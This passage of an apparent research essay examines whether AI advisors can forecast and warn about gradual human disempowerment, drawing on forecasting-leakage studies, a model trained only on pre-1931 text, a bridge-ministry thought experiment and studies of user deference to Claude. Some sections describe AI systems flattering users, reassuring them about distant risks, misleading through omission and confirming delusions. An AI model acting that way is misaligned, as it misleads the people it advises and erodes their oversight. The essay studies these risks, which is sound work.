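AI systems will nevertheless produce numerical long-range forecasts on request. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports asking one company's system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system launched subagents, read websites and answered 7 percent after about five minutes. It gave sensible reasons, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds. The estimate may be excellent, but a forecaster who said 25 percent could have given reasons that sounded as good, and a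 single outcome in 2040 will not show which estimate was better.

### Answers the model already has

A quicker way to test long-range skill would be to ask today's models about the past. A researcher could ask a model to forecast 2020 as if it were 2010, then score the answer at once. But information from after the forecast date can reach the model, a problem called leakage. A model trained on text from 2024 has already been exposed to what happened in 2020.

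*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found extensive leakage when it tested two GPT-6 models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models said they knew the outcomes of most markets in the test period, and one was right in 97.9 percent of those cases and the other in 98.8 percent. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. The Metaculus review cites an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores between models told to pretend ignorance and models that were really ignorant.

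An AI system that can search the web can also find the answer to a past question in an article with the wrong date. One early claim of superhuman forecasting was based on 177 past Metaculus questions, on which an AI system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). The result did not hold up on a different set of questions, and critics suspected that the system's searches had returned information from after the forecast date.

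Even the choice of question can leak information about the outcome. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if someone from the future asked whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, he would reply, "Well, I wasn't until you asked me." People choose questions about 1941 based on what happened that year, so a model tuned on such questions learns that any event they mention probably occurred.

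Leakage, where a model has trained on data from after the forecast date, does not always improve forecasts. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared separately trained models, each with a training cutoff one year later than the last, on monthly American data. Models with leakage typically did worse than the model whose data ended just before the forecast date. But a test is convincing only if the researcher can rule out leakage, most simply by using events after the model's cutoff. That limits the horizon to the time since the cutoff. A ten-year test in 2026 requires a model with a 2016 cutoff, and the models of 2016 could not make such forecasts.

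### The feedback argument

Long-range forecasting skill is hard to measure because of leakage and hard to acquire because feedback is slow. Developers improve a forecasting system by comparing its answers with outcomes and adjusting it. Some do this by hand, reviewing the worst misses each month. Others use reinforcement learning, which automatically rewards a model for good answers, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). In ten years, a developer can complete 40 rounds of forecasting and correction with three-month questions, but would be only halfway through the first round with twenty-year questions.

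*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) adds that practice on short-range questions may teach the wrong habits for long-range ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule over three months but may be a bad one over twenty years.

A small error in a short-range forecast can become a large one over a long horizon. Suppose the transport ministry has a 3 percent chance of losing its ability to check bridge programs in any quarter. One advisor forecasts 3 percent each quarter and another forecasts 1 percent. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0291 and 0.0295, a difference that hardly any tournament would detect. Over fifteen years, or 60 quarters, the first forecast implies a chance of 0.97<sup>60</sup>, about 16 percent, that the ministry keeps the ability throughout, while the second implies 0.99<sup>60</sup>, about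 55 percent. A minister who might wait after hearing 55 percent probably would not after hearing 16 percent.

The best reply to the argument is that long forecasts can be broken into short ones that somebody can score. A government with 100 such ministries could ask both advisors for quarterly forecasts on all of them. In one year it would have about 400 forecasts from each advisor, with the first expecting 12 losses and the second four. The difference between the advisors, too small to detect in one ministry, would be fairly clear by the end of the year.

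The method works as long as the quarterly risk stays the same. In the ministry, the risk would probably rise as the people who can train successors retire. Checking an advisor's forecasts for year two also doesn't test its beliefs about year nine. Some of the missing links concern one-time events, such as how a parliament behaves when the government no longer needs income tax. Breaking the forecast up is still worthwhile because it shows which links rest on evidence. Duvenaud mentioned that Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Such an index could supply dated questions about influence for AI systems to answer every few months.

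### Accurate where people can check

A lack of feedback alone would leave an advisor ignorant about the distant future, but market pressure could also lead it to play down distant risks. Davidson describes this in a scenario he built against his own view, in which AI systems are still reliable on checkable matters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that customers dislike hard truths and that their dislike affects the market immediately. People also come to say that they don't care what happens in twenty years, which makes the systems' silence easier to accept.

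The mechanism is plausible. Suppose a developer trains a model partly on whether its forecasts come true and partly on whether users like its answers. A pleasing but wrong forecast of next month's rainfall soon loses points. But training ends before anyone can check a forecast about the state of the ministry in 2040, so user approval is the only signal. The model could then learn to be careful about rainfall and reassuring about 2040, even if no one intended this. If the users were campaigners against AI, the same training could make the model alarmist instead.

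Davidson thought that truthfulness might well carry over from questions we can check to those we can't. There is some evidence that skill, at least, does. In the first four Metaculus contests, a bot's performance depended most on its underlying model, and simple bots that used the newest models finished in the top five. AI companies built those models mainly for other purposes, so much of the forecasting skill came with general ability. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes the skill will extend from forecasts months ahead to forecasts decades ahead.

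But skill has failed to carry over between question types that seem much more alike. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions matter most to a minister choosing between two arrangements. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind the best people on these questions and expect gradual improvement. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news improved models' forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others. One cause of the worse forecasts was recency bias, in which a model gives too much weight to the latest events. An advisor with this bias would be poorly placed to notice a decline that began ten years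 ago.

Astral Codex Ten writes that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematical questions, by the end of the year. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly for events that have never happened. Some experts reply that these errors may be one large miss rather than many, because all AI abilities improve together. The speed of AI progress is one of the main inputs to any forecast of human influence, so an advisor that underestimated it would put the ministry's point of no return too late.

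### Models that stop in 1930

Duvenaud described to 80,000 Hours a way to test long-range forecasting without waiting for the outcomes. A developer would train a model only on text written up to 1930 and build a forecasting procedure around it, with prompts, intermediate steps and rules for combining answers. The developer would then measure how much probability the model gives to real headlines from 1940 and revise the procedure until the forecasts improve. Finally, the developer would apply the same procedure to a current model and ask about 2035. Only the procedure would carry over, since the current model has different and far more knowledge.

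Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a first model of this kind in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. As an early test, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature and measured how surprising each was to the model, in bits per byte of text. For a 100-byte description, a rise of 0.1 bits per byte means that the model assigns the text a probability about a thousand times lower (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024).

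For a language model with a 1930 knowledge cutoff, surprise at later events rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This is what one would expect if foresight fades within a few decades, but the measure also picks up unfamiliar wording. A sentence about a television debate would score as surprising even if the model had predicted the politics correctly. Duvenaud acknowledged a similar problem with headlines, where one model may beat another merely by guessing a president's nickname. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers treat a second world war as doubtful and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Many careful people in 1930 would also have doubted that there would be a war. The steamships are more worrying because they suggest that the model assumes the future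 will resemble its own time.

Old text is scarce, and transcription errors make it less useful for training. Levine and his co-authors ended their training data at 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then. Software had to transcribe every page from paper, and a model trained on ordinary transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to 70 percent. They think they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a smaller model with an earlier cutoff and the same shortage of text. If such a model fails to foresee the 1970s, the cause may be its limited ability rather than the difficulty of the task.

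Later information also leaks into the training data through wrong dates and modern introductions to old books. The 1930 model had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A later cutoff would provide more text but leave less history to predict. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models, each trained only on data from before its cutoff date, and describes the resulting accuracy as a conservative lower bound.

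More text could not remove the last limit, which is that the twentieth century happened only once. Suppose a researcher turns the 5,000 events into forecasting questions, and that errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.1 because the same war and the same depression affected nearly everything. The number of independent questions they are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 5,000 / (1 + 4,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

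If the developer tries 200 procedures and keeps the best, ten independent questions are far too few to show whether that procedure is good or lucky. Economic forecasting has the same shortage. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) concludes that national economic data provide too few observations to give tests of forecasting skill much power, and recommends that researchers state the smallest improvement their test could have detected.

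Researchers could learn more from the same decades by comparing cases within them. A model trained only on text from before 1930 might rank 300 occupations by how much of their work machines would take over by 1980. World War II affected all of them, so part of its influence would cancel out. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying another approach with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations. Although these histories are simulated, the researchers can generate as many as they want by replaying a game from the same position, changing one decision and observing the range of results.

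### Telling a good forecaster from a confident one

A minister choosing an AI advisor cannot wait until 2040 to check its long-range forecasts, but she can ask for evidence that takes only a year or two to collect. She can first compare the advisor's forecasts with a straight line drawn through past data, to see what the advisor adds. If officials' test scores have fallen three points five times in a row, an advisor that predicts another three-point fall has shown very little skill, because the straight line predicts the same fall.

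She can also ask for forecasts of the same quantity at several distances, such as three months, one year and two years ahead, and see how the advisor's advantage over a straight-line extrapolation fades. Suppose the advisor's errors are half as large as the line's at three months, 80 percent as large at one year and just as large at two. Its ten-year forecast then deserves no more trust than the line's, unless it can explain why year ten should be easier to predict than year two. Hindustan Times cites a study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues that scored superforecasters and ordinary forecasters at both 60 and 300 days. Superforecasters could tell what would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60.

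A minister can detect an advisor's overconfidence fairly quickly if the questions are independent enough. If an advisor gives 90 percent to 20 unrelated claims and only 14 come true, a well-calibrated advisor would do that badly about 1 percent of the time. The minister should also check whether the advisor's ranges widen with time. If the ministry's score moves by about 3 points a year for reasons nobody can foresee, and each year's movement is independent of the last, the typical error grows with the square root of time, to 6 points after four years and 12 after sixteen. An advisor's range for year sixteen should therefore be wider than its range for year one, unless it has a reason to expect the movements to cancel out.

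Other checks can be run without knowing the outcomes. An advisor should give the ministry at least as high a chance of losing its engineers by 2035 as by 2030, and its answer should not change much when someone rewords the question. An advisor that fails these checks has no stable view, though one that passes them can still be wrong.

The minister may learn most by asking two advisors that disagree about year ten for the earliest observation on which their forecasts differ. Suppose one expects new engineers to learn to check bridge programs by working alongside the system, and the other expects them never to learn. The advisors might choose the number of planted errors, out of 100, that this year's recruits find without the system after eighteen months, with one predicting 50 and the other 20. She can run that test well before the deadline for a warning, early in year six. If neither advisor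 can name such an observation, she can't test their disagreement in time, and would do better to compare what would be lost under each arrangement if either of them is right.

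## What an advisor can see from its own position

However capable an advisor is, it has to work from its training data, what its principal tells it and the records it can open. An advisor that can read only the bridge division's files may reason perfectly about that division and still miss what is happening to the ministry. Similarly, a test of new recruits can settle a disagreement between two advisors only if somebody runs it and lets them see the results.

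### Three offices that stop reading

Suppose that the planning, finance and safety offices each read every bridge program before the ministry approves it, and that each independently catches 80 percent of costly errors. Out of 1,000 such errors, 1,000 × 0.2³ = 8 get past all three. The planning office then asks its AI advisor whether its officials could read the advisor's summaries instead of the full programs, which would leave them catching only 10 percent. Finance and safety still read everything, so the advisor calculates that 36 errors would get through (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2). It reasonably tells the planning office that saving thousands of hours of officials' time may justify the 28 additional errors.

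Finance and safety ask their own advisors the same question and get the same answer. Once all three offices have stopped reading, 729 of the 1,000 errors get through, although each advisor reasoned correctly from what its office had told it.

The same thing can happen between institutions. Suppose twenty agencies rely on AI systems for their bridge work, and each plans to hire five outside engineers if its system fails. The country has thirty such engineers to spare, so each agency's advisor can truthfully call the plan sound. If all twenty bought from one supplier and the supplier goes bankrupt, they will need a hundred engineers in the same month. An agency's point of no return therefore depends partly on what other agencies have given up, and its own files don't record that.

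A capable advisor can partly make up for this. If it suspects that finance and safety consult copies of the same model, it can assume they are getting the advice it is about to give and work out what happens if all three offices follow it. It can arrive at 729 without the other offices' files, but it would be guessing how many offices ask, how they describe their work and whether they take the advice. It could still give a general warning and suggest that planning call finance. It would need finance's records to say that finance stopped reading in March.

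### Measuring reliance on oneself

If a minister asks the system that ranks her files whether her officials depend on it too much, its answer becomes part of the advice they depend on. Suppose it says yes and recommends that they reject its first choice more often on railway projects. They do, and the rejection rate, used as an indicator of their independence, rises from 1 percent to 5. But the officials are no more independent, because every extra rejection followed the system's advice. An examiner could test their independence by planting bad recommendations that the system had not flagged and counting how many the officials reject.

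An advisor also has trouble reporting the options it leaves out, which makes agenda control hard to notice. It could keep a public log of the projects it considered and dropped, but the log would omit any project that never occurred to it, such as a tram. Boudreaux told RAND that he lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it suggests. He then has something to compare the answer with, but an official who has never drawn up a list of projects herself would have little to write down.

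### Obeying a warning about obedience

Suppose the advisor tells the minister that she relies on it too much and should train five engineers. If she trains them only because it told her to, she has deferred to it again. This might seem to show that no AI advisor can help people out of this kind of dependence.

That goes too far, because some acts of trust make later ones less necessary. A patient who follows his doctor's advice to get a second opinion is trusting the doctor, and he ends up better able to judge the doctor's advice. Training engineers is similar, since they could challenge the advisor's next recommendation. If the advisor had urged the minister to replace a rival company's system with its own, following that advice would have left her as dependent as before. So the minister can ask of any warning whether heeding it would make the next one easier to check.

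A warning that passes this test can still be false, and five engineers cost money. The minister needs a way to check whether the warning is true, which becomes harder the fewer independent people she has left.

### A week of conversations

The most direct evidence on how people defer to AI assistants comes from inside an AI company. *Who's in Charge?* studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, including Duvenaud and another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, used Clio, a tool that uses AI models to sort and summarize conversations so that researchers see only the patterns. A small model first removed conversations barely related to the subject, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

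The researchers could not see what users really valued or what they did afterwards, so they rated the potential for harm. The table gives approximate rates from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Potential harm | Severe example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user hands over moral judgment systematically | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
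| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe ratings were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent. In software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the figure was below 1 percent. Users mostly invited the behavior by asking what to do or say, and they usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

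These rates are rough, and the researchers warn against reading them as precise. More than 95 percent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate can greatly distort their count. If the model wrongly gave one conversation in 2,000 a severe rating for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the severe cases in that row would be mistakes.

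Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, and it also rose within the riskiest subjects.

The researchers could not explain the rise, even though their company held the conversations. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise took months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the worrying share rises from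 3 to 3.75 percent with no change in how people use the system.

Users who showed signs of having acted against their values rated such conversations below average, often because they regretted a message that Claude had drafted. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above average.

The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's ordinary preference models, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They had Claude write 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, and the preference model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each. Picking from more answers did not make the chosen one much more or much less likely to be disempowering. So the preference model did not favor such answers, as users appeared to, but it did little to filter them out either.

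### Testing how assistants treat people's choices

Conversation records mix the assistant's behavior with the user's, but a benchmark can isolate the assistant's behavior by giving every model the same requests. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 500 requests for each of six behaviors, and another OpenAI model, o3, to score the answers of 25 models by deducting points from a starting score of ten.

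| Behavior | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
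| Encourage learning | Helps a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial advisor | 33.0% |

When users asked for a major decision, the typical model hesitated but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent on leaving decisions to the user, compared with 17.8 percent for xAI's, but Anthropic's were the worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 percent.

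People disagree about what counts as support for agency, and someone who wants a quick answer may find a clarifying question annoying. When 468 online workers scored some of the same answers as o3, o3 agreed with their average better than individual workers agreed with the average of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and advise against treating it as an objective measure of agency. Each test was a single request, in English, and one answer.

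Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, adapted its criteria for longer conversations and tested ten models from 2026. An AI system played a user who pressed the model toward failure for up to six turns. The models showed the desired behavior in 72.7 percent of the tests for desired behavior, and avoided the undesired behavior in only 45.8 percent of the rest. These figures can't be compared with the 2025 scores because the criteria and scoring differ.

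One of the simulated users was choosing between a secure but stagnant job and a promising offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first laid out the considerations, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded a verdict, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, the model admitted it had been too certain and went back to the trade-offs. Anyone who read only the last answer would have thought the model had left the decision to the user throughout. A minister who presses an AI advisor for a verdict may get one in the same way.

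None of this shows whether people as a group are losing influence. An official who understands her file, agrees with the system's ranking and signs with a clear conscience has lost nothing by the standards of *Who's in Charge?*, even if the ministry's last bridge engineer has just retired. The paper accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the individual harm it measures, and it leaves structural losses to future work. Its sample covers consumer chats and excludes purely technical work, so it also misses most of what a ministry would do with AI.

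The benchmarks have the same gap. An assistant with a perfect score on all six behaviors could have advised each of the three offices, asked good questions, corrected their mistakes and left the decision to them, and the offices would still have stopped reading. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they cannot know the long-term consequences of the behavior they tested. The opposite error is also possible, since thousands of people could rely on chatbots for love advice while parliaments and firms remained firmly under human control.

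### Counting across conversations

A tool like Clio could, in principle, notice that the planning, finance and safety offices had all asked about summaries in the same spring. AI companies already hold this kind of data, and Anthropic (2026) tracks consumer and business use for its Economic Index. In its summary of *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic writes that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. It suggests studying individual users over longer periods. Even that would be too narrow for the ministry, because the loss becomes visible when someone compares offices.

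Such a tool would miss whatever happens outside one company's records. The finance office might use a competitor's model, and the safety office might run its own copy of a free one. The records also end when the conversation does, so they don't show whether an official checked the summary against the file. Tools that protect privacy usually suppress results for groups as small as three offices, because a summary of so few people's conversations could identify them. The rater is also an AI model, and what it rates as normal delegation may change from one version to the next.

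*Who's in Charge?* publishes its prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same analysis. A national statistics office could then add up the counts without receiving any conversations. Somebody would have to check that the companies counted honestly, because a high figure would embarrass them.

American aviation offers another model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety incidents from pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns, and it does not regulate the people who report. By comparing reports, analysts can find a confusing runway sign that each pilot encountered only once. But pilots report because something alarmed them, and officials who approve files based on summaries may see nothing that alarms them.

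### Figures that any advisor could read

Governments could publish some of the missing evidence. If each of the twenty agencies had to state how many outside engineers its emergency plan assumed, any advisor could add up the figures and see that the plans assumed a hundred engineers when only thirty were available. An advisor to an opposition party or a journalist could do this as well as the minister's advisor. Each agency would collect its own figures, and a statistics office would publish them.

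Public figures would still leave out anything that nobody had decided to count, such as the British Ministry of Defence's use of AI in policy documents. Agencies would be reporting on themselves, and few would volunteer that they could not run for a week without their system. Outside examiners could run the tests instead, at some cost. Defense and police bodies, where a loss of human control might matter most, would want to keep their results secret. If yearly figures appeared nine months late, the ministry in the example would lose time it can hardly spare.

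Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making. Governments, companies or researchers could run them. He said evaluators now check new models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but have had no way to assess harm to human decision-making. Unlike published statistics, such an audit could come before the damage. But it would have to cover combinations of offices, because an audit of planning alone would find 36 errors where the real danger is 729.

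### An advisor whose job is to watch

An ordinary advisor answers the question it is asked. A government could instead assign one advisor to follow a few trends for years and report on them whether or not a minister asks.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, a public body set up in 2010, does something like this for government finances. It publishes fifty-year projections and has a legal right to the government information it reasonably needs. An office for human control would need a similar right, and would hold records from every ministry. If it relied on an AI system to read them, that system would have more information about the government than any minister, and people would have to ask how much they depended on it. Parliament could limit this by letting the office inspect records but not copy them, and by having people redo a sample of its work each year.

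A standing brief also fixes what the advisor looks for. The law bars the budget office from considering the effects of policies other than the government's, which keeps it out of party politics but also prevents it from comparing a policy with its alternatives. A brief written in year one would list the dangers people had thought of by then, and might omit systems that negotiate with one another in year eight. It would probably cover ministries better than companies, and companies better than culture, where the office would have no right to inspect anything.

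The reports should come out on fixed dates, even when nothing has changed, because silence from an advisor that reports only in emergencies is hard to interpret. In September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without the usual forecast from the budget office, which had offered to prepare one. Critics and investors took the missing forecast itself as a bad sign.

### Warnings in pieces

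Suppose the advisor warns in year three that fewer than five people will be able to check a bridge program by the end of year six unless the ministry starts training successors now. The forecast depends on five claims, and somebody could check each of them.

| Claim | Who could check it without the system |
|---|---|
| Seven officials can check a program today | An outside examiner, with planted errors |
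| Three of them will retire by the end of year six | The personnel office, from dates of birth and a short conversation with each |
| A recruit needs three years to learn | The head of the division, from the records of recent recruits |
| The ministry needs at least five such people | Engineers at a similar agency |
| No other agency can lend any | Anyone with a telephone |

If the minister then starts the training, she is acting on evidence her own staff have confirmed. The ministry holds nearly all of it, so a parliamentary committee would need access to repeat the check.

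Breaking a warning into separate claims also shows how much it assumes. If each of the five claims has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, there is only a 59 percent chance that all five are. But the claims affect the decision in different ways. If a recruit needs only two years, the minister has another year to decide. If another agency can lend two engineers, she has a stopgap. If eight officials can check a program today, she will still have five at the end of year six, and the warning was premature. A good advisor would say which of the claims, if false, would change its recommendation.

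Longer warnings may contain more claims than anyone has time to check. If 4 of 40 claims are false and the minister's staff check 8 at random, they have about a 61 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. It would be better to also check the claims that matter most, and to choose the random ones after the advisor has committed to the full list.

An advisor could still mislead her with only true claims, by leaving out that the ministry had already hired two graduates. A second advisor, or an official told to argue the other side, might notice the omission.

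The method works much better for losses of skill and staff than for changes in culture. An advisor might warn that people's political opinions are drifting because AI systems write so much of what they read. A researcher could, with difficulty, check what share of articles AI systems wrote, but no one could check what people would have believed otherwise, so most readers could accept the warning only on trust.

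Even the ministry loses its means of testing officials' skill as the skill itself disappears. In year three, an engineer who has reviewed bridge programs for twenty years can write the planted errors herself. By year ten, the ministry might have to ask the system to write the test of whether officials can do without it. The engineer could write several years' worth of tests before she retires and lock them in a safe, but the later ones would not cover building methods that engineers developed after she left.
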